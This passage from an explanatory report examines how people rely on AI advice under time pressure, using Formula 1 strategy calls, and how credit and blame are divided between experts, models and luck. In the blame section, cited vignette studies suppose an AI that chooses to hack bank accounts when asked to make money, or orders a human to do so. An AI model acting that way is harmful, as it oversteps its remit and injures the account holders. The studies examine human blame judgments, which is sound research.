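| Reoffending | 54%, 31% | 42%, 75% |
| Second date | 59%, 37% | 32%, 65% |

A unanimous panel made people more likely to follow advice, whether it was good or bad. In two of the tasks, a single dissenter on a panel of five reduced the pressure to conform. When the panel split three to two, participants became less confident and their answers were no better than before they saw the advice. Some of the conformity was sensible, because unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones, but one participant reported feeling obliged to go along with the majority.

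Participants had no deadline, and they read the AIs' advice one at a time, so a larger panel took longer to read. In a race, a program could combine the models' answers instantly and show a single recommendation, with a warning if the models disagreed. Tsuchiya and Baba cite research in which a simple average or majority vote usually beat people who chose between advisers themselves.

### Why models agree on the same mistake

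A panel's agreement is reassuring only if its members make different mistakes. If three models are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together in 2.7 per cent of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, they will be wrong together in 30 per cent of cases, and their unanimous answer will be no more reliable than one model's.

Models that share training data can easily learn the same mistake. If a false claim appears on many websites, every language model trained on them may repeat it. If three tyre models learn from one unusually wet race, all three may badly underestimate the hard tyres. Buying the models from different companies would not help if the companies used the same timing data.

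*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models choose the same wrong answer. On one public test, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for which company had made them. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so shared training data may not explain all the agreement. Whatever the cause, a team that replaces all its models with more accurate ones may have fewer errors but be less likely to spot those that remain through disagreement between models.

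For forecasts, the benefit of averaging depends on the correlation *r* between the models' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together. If *n* models are equally accurate and none leans consistently high or low,

*error of the average = error of one model × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)*

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. At that level, averaging three models' forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8 per cent, compared with 42 per cent if their errors were unrelated. Averaging five would reduce it by 10 per cent.

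The models' errors are correlated partly because a result that nobody could foresee makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. Spiro suggests that overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs also contribute, but did not test which of these mattered. A second model is most useful when it uses different data, such as live weather radar instead of the timing stream.

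### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick decision so that people have to think before accepting advice. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for the same purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three versions. People had to answer before seeing an AI's suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

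The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. The researchers compared forcing with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The results for identifying the ingredient were as follows.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
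|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, and forcing raised people's accuracy on those meals by 19 percentage points. That should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points, but it rose by only one, which suggests that people also rejected more of the AI's right answers. Even with forcing, people did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

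Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed most clearly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, and Buçinca and colleagues had also found that such people benefited less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns writing with AI, warns that too much interruption can increase mental effort and worsen performance.

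Cognitive forcing takes time, which is scarce in these decisions. A 30-second wait is longer than many pit calls take. In Swaroop and colleagues' timed alien-medicine puzzles, having people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance but added 14 seconds per puzzle.

One response is to require people to answer before seeing the AI's advice only where this helps most. In a further analysis of the timed puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues looked separately at the half of participants who over-relied more. Answering first raised this group's accuracy on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 per cent. On easy puzzles it slowed them down without making them more accurate, and the other participants gained little from it on any puzzle. The analysis was exploratory, so a control room would need to confirm the pattern with its own staff before applying different rules to different people.

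Strategists can also make an initial plan before the time pressure begins, as Red Bull did in China. When the safety car appears, they only have to compare that plan with the model's recommendation, although in a hurry they may stick with an outdated plan.

### Showing advice only where it is likely to help

Selective display withholds advice that would probably make a decision worse. The program has to predict what the person would do without the advice and how they would respond to it. For a choice between two options, showing the advice helps on average if

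*u × a > v × b*

Here *u* is the chance that the model is right and the person would be wrong on their own, and *a* is the chance that the person would then accept the advice. Similarly, *v* is the chance that the model is wrong and the person would be right on their own, and *b* is the chance that the person would then accept the advice. The right-hand side must also include any loss from the time spent reading.

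Suppose that, in 100 ordinary pit calls, only the model would be right in 20 and only the strategist in 10. If the strategist accepts 60 per cent of the model's right advice and 40 per cent of its wrong advice, showing the advice corrects 12 mistakes and causes four. In 100 calls in changeable weather, only the model might be right in five and only the strategist in 30. At the same acceptance rates, showing the advice would correct three mistakes and cause 12, so the program should not show it.

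Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system that chooses when to give advice. In a large experiment, it improved decisions more than constant advice did. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) also tailors advice to each person's past decisions and tolerance for being contradicted. In *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), the program uses people's confidence in their own first decision to help estimate whether they will accept advice. Asking for that decision and a confidence rating would bring back the delay that makes cognitive forcing hard to use when people have only seconds to decide.

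In the 2026 fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, hiding the AI's uncertain probabilities barely reduced people's accuracy, though they had no deadline. The Copenhagen cardiac arrest alerts were a simple form of selective display on real emergency calls, and they made no clear difference. But the system chose which calls to flag by the patient's estimated risk, without predicting whether the dispatcher would miss the arrest.

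Swaroop and colleagues found that people who weren't under time pressure accepted more bad recommendations when advice appeared with only some of the puzzles. They found no such effect under time pressure, perhaps because reliance was already high. People may also mistake a lack of advice or warnings for approval. At US Central Command, some personnel expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, so a file without a warning could look as if the software had checked it. A display that reads "no advice: weather not included" would avoid that confusion and take about a second to read.

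### Showing how reliable the advice is

A confidence figure is quicker to read than an explanation, and people can use it to decide which recommendations to question. But the figure has to be calibrated. If only 65 of 100 past recommendations marked 80 per cent were right, the screen should show 65 per cent when the model next gives 80 per cent.

The probabilities that language models give often need this correction. In Spiro's forecasting test, they differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 8 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 15 for Gemini. All three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. These were older models, and a racing team would have to use its own past races to check the calibration of whichever model it used.

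A calibrated confidence figure helps only if people use it well. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants a message stating the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. These participants did no better than those who saw only an explanation. However, Marusich and colleagues cite their own 2024 experiment, in which showing a prediction's uncertainty improved decisions. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists misread middling probabilities even without a time limit, so people with only a few seconds may do no better.

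A team can save time by agreeing beforehand how to respond to different levels of model confidence. For example, it could follow the model when confidence is above 85 per cent, check one named fact when it is between 60 and 85, and use its own plan when it is below 60. The team should base these cut-offs on its own results, but they offer no protection when the model is wrong with high confidence.

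### Practising on planted errors

People who work with a reliable system rarely see it fail, so they get little practice at catching its mistakes. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues saw attention decline within a single experiment, in which 47 participants matched 50 short biographies to occupations with an AI that was wrong once in every five cases. Among people who did all 50 in one session, the fitted trend in over-reliance rose from about 47 per cent at the start to 60 per cent at the end, while the time they spent on each case fell. Splitting the work into short sessions gave no clear overall improvement.

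Airport security has a similar problem because real bombs are extremely rare. Airports usually deal with it by inserting artificial images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The screener has to respond as if the weapon were real, and the software then reveals that it was artificial. This gives screeners regular practice and supervisors a record of what each person misses.

A racing team or a dispatch service could likewise plant faulty recommendations, but only in rehearsal. A driver who follows a planted instruction cannot undo the pit stop, whereas a screener's false alarm causes only a moment's delay. The team could replay old races at full speed and insert faults it has reason to fear, such as a false gap between cars or last year's tyre data. The exercise takes hours to prepare but adds no time to decisions during the race.

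Planted errors also let the team measure over-reliance. If a model is wrong in 2 per cent of 40 recommendations a season, the team will see about one real error a year, too few to judge anyone by. Twenty planted errors would give a rough estimate for each strategist. The team should mix them with many more right recommendations and also count how often strategists reject the right ones, or it will reward them for distrusting everything.

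Planting errors at the start of training may create lasting under-reliance. Earlier research had found that early mistakes can make people distrust a system, so Swaroop and colleagues made the AI's first two recommendations correct. Chen and colleagues did the same for the first five items.

None of the trials of explanations, model panels or cognitive forcing trained people in this way, so we can't use them to estimate how much such training would reduce over-reliance when people have four seconds to decide. A team could find out by training half its strategists and then testing all of them on new faults under the real time limit. The faults must be new because someone who has learned to spot a false gap may still miss outdated tyre data.

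## How much of an outcome was due to the expert, the model or luck?

A team that wins after following a model's advice will want to know whether the advice caused the win. At the 2025 Italian Grand Prix at Monza, Max Verstappen was leading for Red Bull when he cut across the first chicane while fighting Lando Norris, and stayed in front. A driver who gains a place by leaving the track risks a time penalty unless he gives it back. Jack Harington, who manages Red Bull's technical partnerships, told CNBC that an AI agent had advised giving the place back. According to Mee, the team saw the situation differently but followed the advice. Verstappen let Norris through at the start of lap 2, passed him again on lap 4 and won by 19.2 seconds.

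### Did the advice win at Monza?

The agent can be credited with the win only if Verstappen would have lost had he kept the place, and we can't observe what would have happened. The closest comparison is the Saudi Arabian Grand Prix earlier that season, described in RacingNews365's *Red Bull explain 'difficult' Max Verstappen instruction after major Lando Norris flashpoint*. Verstappen left the track at the first corner, kept the lead, received a five-second penalty and finished 2.8 seconds behind the winner. According to the article, the stewards said they had halved the usual ten-second penalty because the incident happened at the first corner of the first lap.

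The advice probably did not decide the race at Monza. If the rest of the race had gone the same way, Verstappen would still have won by 14 seconds with the shorter penalty or 9 with the longer one. This calculation is rough, because a penalty might have put him behind other cars, and Norris lost time in a slow pit stop.

The advice may still have been good. Red Bull's team principal, Laurent Mekies, said afterwards that the team had no idea at the time whether its car would be faster than the McLarens. In a race as close as the Saudi one, a penalty could have lost Verstappen the win.

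How much the agent influenced the decision is also uncertain. Red Bull built the tool with Oracle, its title sponsor, and Harington's job is to look after such partners, so he has a reason to choose flattering examples. In Formula 1's *‘Perfection’*, published after the race, Mekies praised the people on the pit wall for making their own assessment and did not mention AI. They may have made that assessment after seeing the agent's advice, or they may have made the same decision without it. A strategist who remembered Saudi Arabia could have recommended giving the place back without any AI. When Goldstuck (2025) interviewed Harington about a month after Monza for *When data wins the day in F1 racing*, Harington's example of a race-winning call was a pit stop at Imola.

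The dates also cast doubt on Harington's account. Five months after Monza, Red Bull Racing's *Oracle Extends Title Partnership in Multi-year Deal* (2026) announced a "new" strategy agent that the team and Oracle would implement that season. But in March 2025, Oracle (2025) had already described a pilot in which a language model searched past rulings to help the team prepare a protest within the 30 minutes allowed after a race. Mee reports that the agent developed from such a search tool. Harington's account can therefore be true if the Monza advice came from an early version of the agent.

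In Reuters' *Motor racing-Driven by data, Oracle and Red Bull extend F1 title partnership* (2026), Mekies said that the team could ask the agent during a race how likely the team was to be punished for keeping a position. That use fits the incident well, but he did not say that the team had asked the agent at Monza.

Harington's description of the technology has also changed. In late 2025 he said in Computer Weekly's *How Oracle Red Bull Racing is driving Formula 1 into the future* that AI "doesn't decide for us", but by October 2026 he said the agent was "actually making decisions for us". By his own account, the team could have refused the advice at Monza, so the team still made the decision.

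### A rival's guess about Barcelona

People sometimes credit AI with a racing team's decisions when they have only watched the race. Fabrizio Pilotti, chief innovation officer at the Aston Martin team, told Tom's Guide that Lewis Hamilton's win for the rival Ferrari team at Barcelona in June 2026 "was an AI strategy". Hamilton stopped three times while his main rivals stopped twice, and Pilotti said people would not normally have calculated it that way (*Lewis Hamilton winning in Barcelona 'was an AI strategy'*).

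An unusual plan is weak evidence that AI was involved, since a person or an ordinary simulation can also produce one. The track was very hot and tyres wore out quickly, and Simone Berra, chief engineer at the tyre supplier Pirelli, said that three stops were clearly faster on paper for a car with no traffic. In Pitpass' *Barcelona Catalunya Grand Prix Race team notes Pirelli*, another Pirelli official credited the insight of some teams. Pilotti offered no information from inside Ferrari.

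Ferrari was also lucky. On lap 40 of 66, Fernando Alonso's Aston Martin broke down, and officials declared a virtual safety car, which requires every driver to slow down. Hamilton was 18 seconds ahead with one stop still to make. He stopped while the others were driving slowly, so he lost less time to them. He rejoined 2.9 seconds in front and won by 19.6 seconds.

Mercedes, whose cars were chasing Hamilton, later calculated that without the virtual safety car he would have retaken the lead with two or three laps left and won by a second or two, according to The Race's *Hamilton's real Barcelona pace advantage explained* (2026). On those figures, the virtual safety car accounts for nearly all of his winning margin, but he would have won without it. A small error in the analysis would change that conclusion. Berra doubted that Hamilton could have overtaken three fast drivers, and Mercedes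 might have let its quicker car go ahead of the other one. Ferrari's team principal, Fred Vasseur, was sure Hamilton would have won, but said in Autosport's *Why Vasseur believes Hamilton didn't need the VSC to win F1's Barcelona* that he did not want to do the calculation.

The Race also estimated how much of Hamilton's speed came from his tyres. Each lap of tyre age slowed a car by about 0.15 seconds a lap, and his last set was five laps newer than that of George Russell, who finished second. Newer tyres should therefore have made Hamilton 0.75 seconds a lap faster than Russell. He was about 0.85 seconds faster, which leaves only 0.1 seconds for the car, the driver and everything else. Even that remainder is doubtful, because Russell was fighting his teammate and had a wrongly adjusted front wing.

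### Good decisions and good results

Concluding that Verstappen's and Hamilton's teams decided well because both drivers won would be an example of outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this bias in a series of experiments reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one scenario, a man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician went ahead. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that the man died. They rated the decision more highly when he survived, although the physician had the same information beforehand in both cases.

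The bias also appeared in judgments of gambles for money. People rated a gambler's reasoning more highly when the option the gambler had turned down would have paid badly. Those who were asked said results should not affect their ratings, but the results did affect them.

In these experiments, participants knew everything the decider knew, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from the result. In a real control room, results can be useful evidence, though a single failure shows very little. If a strategist's "80 per cent" calls succeed only half the time over a long period, the strategist is overconfident or missing something.

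### Scoring a call by what it was worth at the time

A team can reduce outcome bias by scoring a call from the forecasts available when it was made:

*value of the call = expected result of the option chosen − expected result of the alternative*

In Méndez and Thraves's simulation of the 2024 Saudi Arabian Grand Prix, stopping for medium tyres earned an average of 12.13 championship points, and staying out earned 9.90. A strategist who stayed out would score −2.23, the difference between the two averages, even if the car won and earned 25 points. The 15.1 points above the expected 9.90 would come from what happened after the decision, including luck, the driving and later decisions.

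The Monza decision can be scored in the same way with invented numbers. Let *q* be the chance of a penalty for keeping the lead. Suppose Verstappen has a 50 per cent chance of winning if he gives the place back, 70 per cent if he keeps it without a penalty and 30 per cent if he keeps it and is penalised. Giving it back is better if

*50 > 70 × (1 − q) + 30 × q*

which means when *q* is above 50 per cent. If the team puts *q* at 40 per cent, keeping the lead gives a 54 per cent chance of winning, so the team prefers to keep it. If the agent has searched past rulings and puts *q* at 80 per cent, keeping the lead gives only 38 per cent. Following the agent then adds 12 percentage points to the chance of winning if its estimate is right, but loses 4 if the team's is right. Verstappen's win does not show which estimate was better, because he gave the place back and the stewards never had to decide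 on a penalty for keeping it.

Judging a strategist's decisions by their results alone would take far too long. Suppose those decisions raise a car's chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent. Over 400 races, chance alone would typically move the share of wins by 2.5 percentage points, so the five-point improvement would be only just distinguishable from luck. At a little over 20 races a season, 400 races would take nearly two decades.

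Expected-value scoring is quicker, but it is only as good as the forecast. If the model that recommended an action also scores it, following the model's advice will always look right, even when the strategist overrode it because of information the model lacked, such as a report of rain. The team should therefore score decisions with a separate model where it can, and include what the strategist knew at the time.

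### Degree of responsibility

An expected-value score shows what a call was worth, but not how to divide the credit between the people and models behind it. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from whether one party's act made the difference. If it was a cause of the outcome,

*degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)*

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before that act becomes decisive. An act that was not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote was decisive, so *k* is 0 and each supporter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each scores 1/6.

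Suppose three reviewers approve a strike that requires all three approvals. Any of them could have stopped it, so each has a responsibility score of 1. If only two approvals were required, one reviewer would have to withhold approval before either of the other two approvals became decisive, so each scores 1/2. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so adding reviewers with a veto doesn't reduce anyone's score.

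For the decision to give the place back at Monza, the advice's score depends on whether the team already wanted to do so, which is disputed. This assumes that either the team's own view or the agent's advice would have been enough. If the team wanted to keep the place, as Harington says, the advice was decisive and scores 1. If the team already wanted to give it back, the advice would have been decisive only if the team's view had been different, so it scores 1/2.

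The score also depends on how the case is described. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Each scores 1/2 if the description records only who threw, but Suzy scores 1 and Billy 0 if it also records whose rock hit. Suzy's score of 1 relies on imagining that Billy's accurate throw misses, and it returns to 1/2 if the investigator rules that out as unreasonable. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a later version of the definition that takes account of what is normal or typical.

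*k* also ignores how many ways there are to make an act decisive, because it counts only the easiest one. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives a case with three parties, in which the first and third are jointly responsible for a result, and so are the second and third. All three score 1/2, although the third belongs to both pairs and the others to only one.

Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as their average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible beforehand. For example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the live one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

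Suppose a reviewer's approval is decisive, and the reviewer believes there is a 2 per cent chance that a target is a school. If it turns out to be one, the reviewer's blame is 0.02. If a proper check would have raised that chance to 60 per cent, the blame is 0.6 when judged by what the reviewer should have known. The formula does not determine whether to judge reviewers by what they believed or by what they should have known. It also leaves out intentions and the alternatives open to the person, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for a moral judgment.

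### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides a total between the parties that produced it. It averages what each party adds over every order in which they could have joined. For an expert and a model,

*expert's credit = ½ × [(expert alone − neither) + (both − model alone)]*

Suppose a car has a 40 per cent chance of success without the expert or the model, 60 per cent with only the expert, 70 per cent with only the model and 75 per cent with both. The expert adds 20 percentage points when joining first and 5 when joining after the model, so the expert's credit is the average, 12.5 points. The model adds 30 points when joining first and 15 when joining after the expert, so its credit is 22.5 points. The two credits add up to the full 35-point rise.

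If the car then succeeds, 40 of the 100 points are ones it would have had anyway, 12.5 come from the expert, 22.5 from the model and 25 from whatever happened afterwards. This is as close as any of these measures comes to dividing a result between expert, model and luck. But the 40 points still include the contributions of the car and the driver, and the last 25 include later decisions as well as luck.

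The Shapley value is the only way of dividing credit that meets all four conditions restated in *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026). The credits must add up to the value produced, a party that never adds anything must get nothing, parties that always add the same amount must get the same credit, and the credit for two combined results must equal the sum of the credits for each.

A fair division of credit is not always a good guide to whom a team should employ. The expert is credited with 12.5 points but adds only 5 once the model is installed, and the 5 points are what to compare with the expert's salary. If success with both were 65 per cent instead of 75, the expert would lower the model's success rate by 5 points but still receive 7.5 points of credit, because the expert helps when there is no model. This is augmentation without synergy, the average result in the experiments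 that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

Paying people by their Shapley credit can also encourage bad decisions. Suppose a strategist can choose between a plan worth 10 points that the model made alone and a plan worth 1 point that the strategist made alone. The strategist gets no credit for choosing the better plan and 1 point for choosing the worse one. Doron-Arad and Mossel wrote about software, legal documents and scientific results, but their proof covers choices like this one. They show that the problem remains even if the rule about combined results is relaxed so that overlapping contributions earn no extra credit. Under such rules, credit cannot depend on the better option that someone turned down.

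They also describe a rule that avoids the problem by splitting the value equally among everyone who could have contributed under at least one of the options. The strategist would then get 5 points for choosing the model's plan and 0.5 for choosing their own. A shared team bonus works similarly, but it doesn't show who contributed more.

### How far the advice predicts the action

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much a person contributes over many decisions. They define human responsibility as the share of uncertainty about the system's final action that remains once all the machine's outputs are known. If the person has the final choice and the machine supplies only a recommendation, this becomes

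*responsibility = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X)*

*X* is the person's action and *Y* is the recommendation. *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. When there are two possible actions, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*,

*H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)*

Suppose a strategist stops the car in half of all cases and stays out in the other half. An observer who hasn't seen the model's recommendation has one bit of uncertainty about what the strategist will do. If the strategist departs from the advice 5 per cent of the time, whichever action it recommends, an observer who has seen it has 0.29 bits of uncertainty left. The strategist's responsibility is the remaining uncertainty divided by the original uncertainty, or 0.29. It would be 0.08 if the strategist departed from the advice 1 per cent of the time, and 0 if the strategist always followed it.

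Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon system in which an operator could always overrule the machine. They assumed the operator was rational and knew how reliable the machine was. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, human responsibility fell below 0.2. When the two were equally good, human responsibility ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8, and was lower when both were very accurate.

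The measure gave the same result whether the operator had to approve each attack or only had the power to stop it, but it doesn't account for how long the operator has to act. An operator with four seconds to stop an attack may not manage it, so the two arrangements could be very different in practice. The measure also assumes that the person and the machine behave consistently over the period studied.

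A more basic objection is that a recommendation can predict someone's action without influencing it. A strategist who decides without seeing the model's recommendation, and happens to agree with it 95 per cent of the time, also scores 0.29. Someone who always does the opposite of what the model recommends scores 0, because the recommendation predicts the action perfectly. Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin scores 1. The measure can show that a reviewer rarely changes anything, but not whether the reviewer is careless or has checked carefully and agreed.

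The three measures can therefore give different results for the same person. If a strategist approves every recommendation but could refuse any of them, the degree of responsibility for each action is 1, because a refusal would have changed it. Douer and Meyer's measure is 0. In the Shapley example, the success rate with both the strategist and the model would be 70 per cent, the same as with the model alone, but the strategist would still receive 10 of the 30 points gained. An investigator can use the degree of responsibility to find out who could have prevented a particular strike. Douer and Meyer's measure is more useful for finding out whether human approval changes anything over a year.

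### Credit across a series of decisions

Most results follow from several decisions. At Barcelona, Ferrari planned for three stops and later brought Hamilton in under the virtual safety car. In an invented version of that race, the chance of winning is 20 per cent with neither decision, 45 with only the plan, 25 with only the later stop and 85 with both. The Shapley value gives 42.5 points to the plan and 22.5 to the later stop. A strategist who looked only at the later stop would credit it with the full rise from 45 to 85, or 40 points, but without the plan it would have added only 5.

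*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) extends this to long sequences by treating each action as a party that can earn credit. The method starts from what happened and estimates how the result would have differed if a baseline policy had chosen some of the actions instead. Each action's credit is its Shapley value over these comparisons.

If one decision had been different, the people and models involved would also have acted differently afterward. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) separates the effects of these reactions. In its example, an AI and a clinician treat a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Changing one decision affects the patient partly through the AI's later actions and partly through the clinician's. The method uses Shapley values to divide this effect between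 them and attributes the larger share to the AI's response.

For a race, this would mean simulating how the drivers, strategists and rival teams would have responded to each alternative. At Barcelona, the answer might depend on whether Mercedes would have swapped its two cars. Analysts would also have to choose the baseline policy, and a weak baseline makes every real decision look good. They could test the simulator only against races that took place.

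### What a team has to record

All these methods need records that a list of results does not provide.

| Method | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Expected-value score | The forecast for every option at the moment of choice, and the information behind it |
| Degree of responsibility | Who recommended, approved or could have stopped the action, and what each would otherwise have done |
| Shapley value | Results of similar decisions with neither, with the expert alone, with the model alone and with both |
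| Douer and Meyer's measure | Every recommendation and the action that followed |
| Credit across a series | The whole sequence of situations, actions and chance events, and a simulator that can replay it |

The expert's view before seeing the advice is the easiest of these to lose. A strategist can record it by entering a plan a few laps earlier. The software can automatically save the forecast, the model's version and the time of each recommendation. A recording of the intercom can preserve the reason for an override.

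The Shapley value also requires results with the expert alone and with neither the expert nor the model. A team that has a model will rarely get these from real races. It can estimate the first by having strategists replay old races without the model, and the second by running a simple default plan in the simulator. Adding the driver as a third party would raise the number of combinations from four to eight.

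The records have to include routine calls and failures. Harington's two examples, Monza and Imola, were both wins, so they cannot show how often the same advice led to a loss. Even with complete records, one decision can change a score substantially when there are few cases. In a season with 40 recommendations, a strategist who departs from the advice 5 per cent of the time does so twice. One departure fewer would lower Douer and Meyer's score from about 0.29 to 0.17, and one more would raise it to 0.38.

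For Monza, a few timestamped records could settle most of the dispute about the agent's part in the decision if they showed what the team intended before it saw the advice, what the agent recommended and when the team gave Verstappen the instruction. The value of the advice would still be an estimate, because no record from that race can show what penalty the stewards would have given him for staying in front.

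## Whom do people credit and blame?

Colleagues, journalists and juries usually judge who contributed what to a result from a short account of what happened, rather than by using a formula. Psychologists study such judgments with vignettes, invented stories that differ in one detail, such as whether a worker's partner was a person or an AI.

### An AI partner instead of a human one

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes four vignette studies with a total of 1,801 people. In each story, a bank employee processed loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague, and an investigation later found that the team had made a mistake. Nothing in the story suggested which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher number assigned more of it to the employee.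 Some participants imagined being the employee, while others judged someone else in that role.

| Mistake and person judged | With an AI partner | With a human partner | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: discrimination, oneself | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| Study 2: falsified finances, an employee | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| Study 2: filing error, an employee | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| Study 3: unaffordable loans, oneself | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
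| Study 4: discrimination, an employee | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| Study 4: discrimination, oneself | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

Cohen's d, like Hedges' g, is measured in standard deviations. In every comparison, participants assigned more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI, even when they were judging themselves. This is surprising, because people tend to shift blame away from themselves and many distrust algorithms.

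Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the result to perceived autonomy, meaning how free each member seems to be to choose what to do. People think of an AI as working within limits that others have set. The human partner could have questioned or overruled the AI, so the human seems to have had a real choice. In the second study, participants rated the human's autonomy about 18 points higher when the partner was an AI. Statistically, this difference accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which responsibility rose. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have chosen a rating that justified their first answer.

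The result seems to conflict with the drone experiment by Salatino and colleagues because the two use different baselines. In the drone experiment, officers and cadets felt less responsible when an AI advised them than when they decided alone. Someone who works alone would presumably take all 100 points on the bank slider, whereas people took between 48 and 65 with an AI partner and between 41 and 55 with a human partner. If a dispatch centre replaces one of two human reviewers with a model, the remaining reviewer may therefore get more of the blame for a mistake while doing the same job as before.

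In a small study of 48 people, *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026) found that those who expected automation to be perfect blamed a human analyst less and the AI more.

### Who chose the act and who carried it out

The bank stories did not specify who made the mistake. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, stated exactly what each party did. In their five experiments, British and American participants read about a theft from bank accounts and rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not require blaming the other less. The table combines the second experiment (159 people) and the third (160 people), which swapped the roles of the human and the AI.

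| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI | Effect size (d_z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack the accounts, and it does | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| Human asks AI to make money, and AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |
| AI tells human to hack the accounts, and the human does | 87 | 57 | 0.73 |
| AI asks human to make money, and the human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 | 1.80 |

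Here d_z is the average gap between the two ratings divided by how much that gap varied from one participant to the next.

When only one party had chosen the crime, participants blamed that party more, but they blamed a human more than an AI for the same choice. A human who was asked to make money and chose hacking got 94 points of blame, while an AI that did the same got 74. When one party gave the order and the other obeyed, the human got about 87 points in either role. Carro and Lagnado also suggest perceived autonomy as the reason, since a human can refuse an order and people may doubt that an AI can.

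The story in which the AI orders a human to hack a bank is the closest to a person acting on a model's recommendation. It suggests that the person would get most of the blame and the model some. But hacking a bank is obviously wrong and a bad tyre recommendation is not obviously bad, so observers might be more forgiving of a strategist who follows one.

Participants held the human user less responsible when the story included more parties. In the fourth experiment, the company that developed the AI had either ignored the results of its own safety tests or failed to run them. Participants rated the company as a major cause of the theft. They rated the user lower than when the story left the company out, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. The fifth experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money,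 the split lowered the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. How an accident report describes a system may therefore affect how readers judge its operator. The dispute over Minab, for example, involves a database, a planning system and a language model, which a report could present as one system or as three.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied how people assign blame when humans and machines act independently, with neither supervising the other. Across three studies, 628 people read stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. They blamed whoever broke a norm more than whoever followed one, and it made no difference whether the offender was human or machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

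In a larger study, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, almost 5,000 people judged accidents in cars that a human and a machine drove together. When only one of them had made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one. When both had, people blamed the human more. This suggests that people blame the culprit when the evidence implicates only one party, but lean towards blaming the human when it implicates both or, as at the bank, neither. The hacking stories with swapped roles don't fit this explanation, because the culprit was obvious and participants still blamed the AI less than a human for the same choice.

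McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found that people blamed soldiers who caused harm themselves more than soldiers who had handed their duties to autonomous robots. As the soldier became less involved, people shifted blame to the manufacturer and the technology company's executives.

### Cause, blame and responsibility

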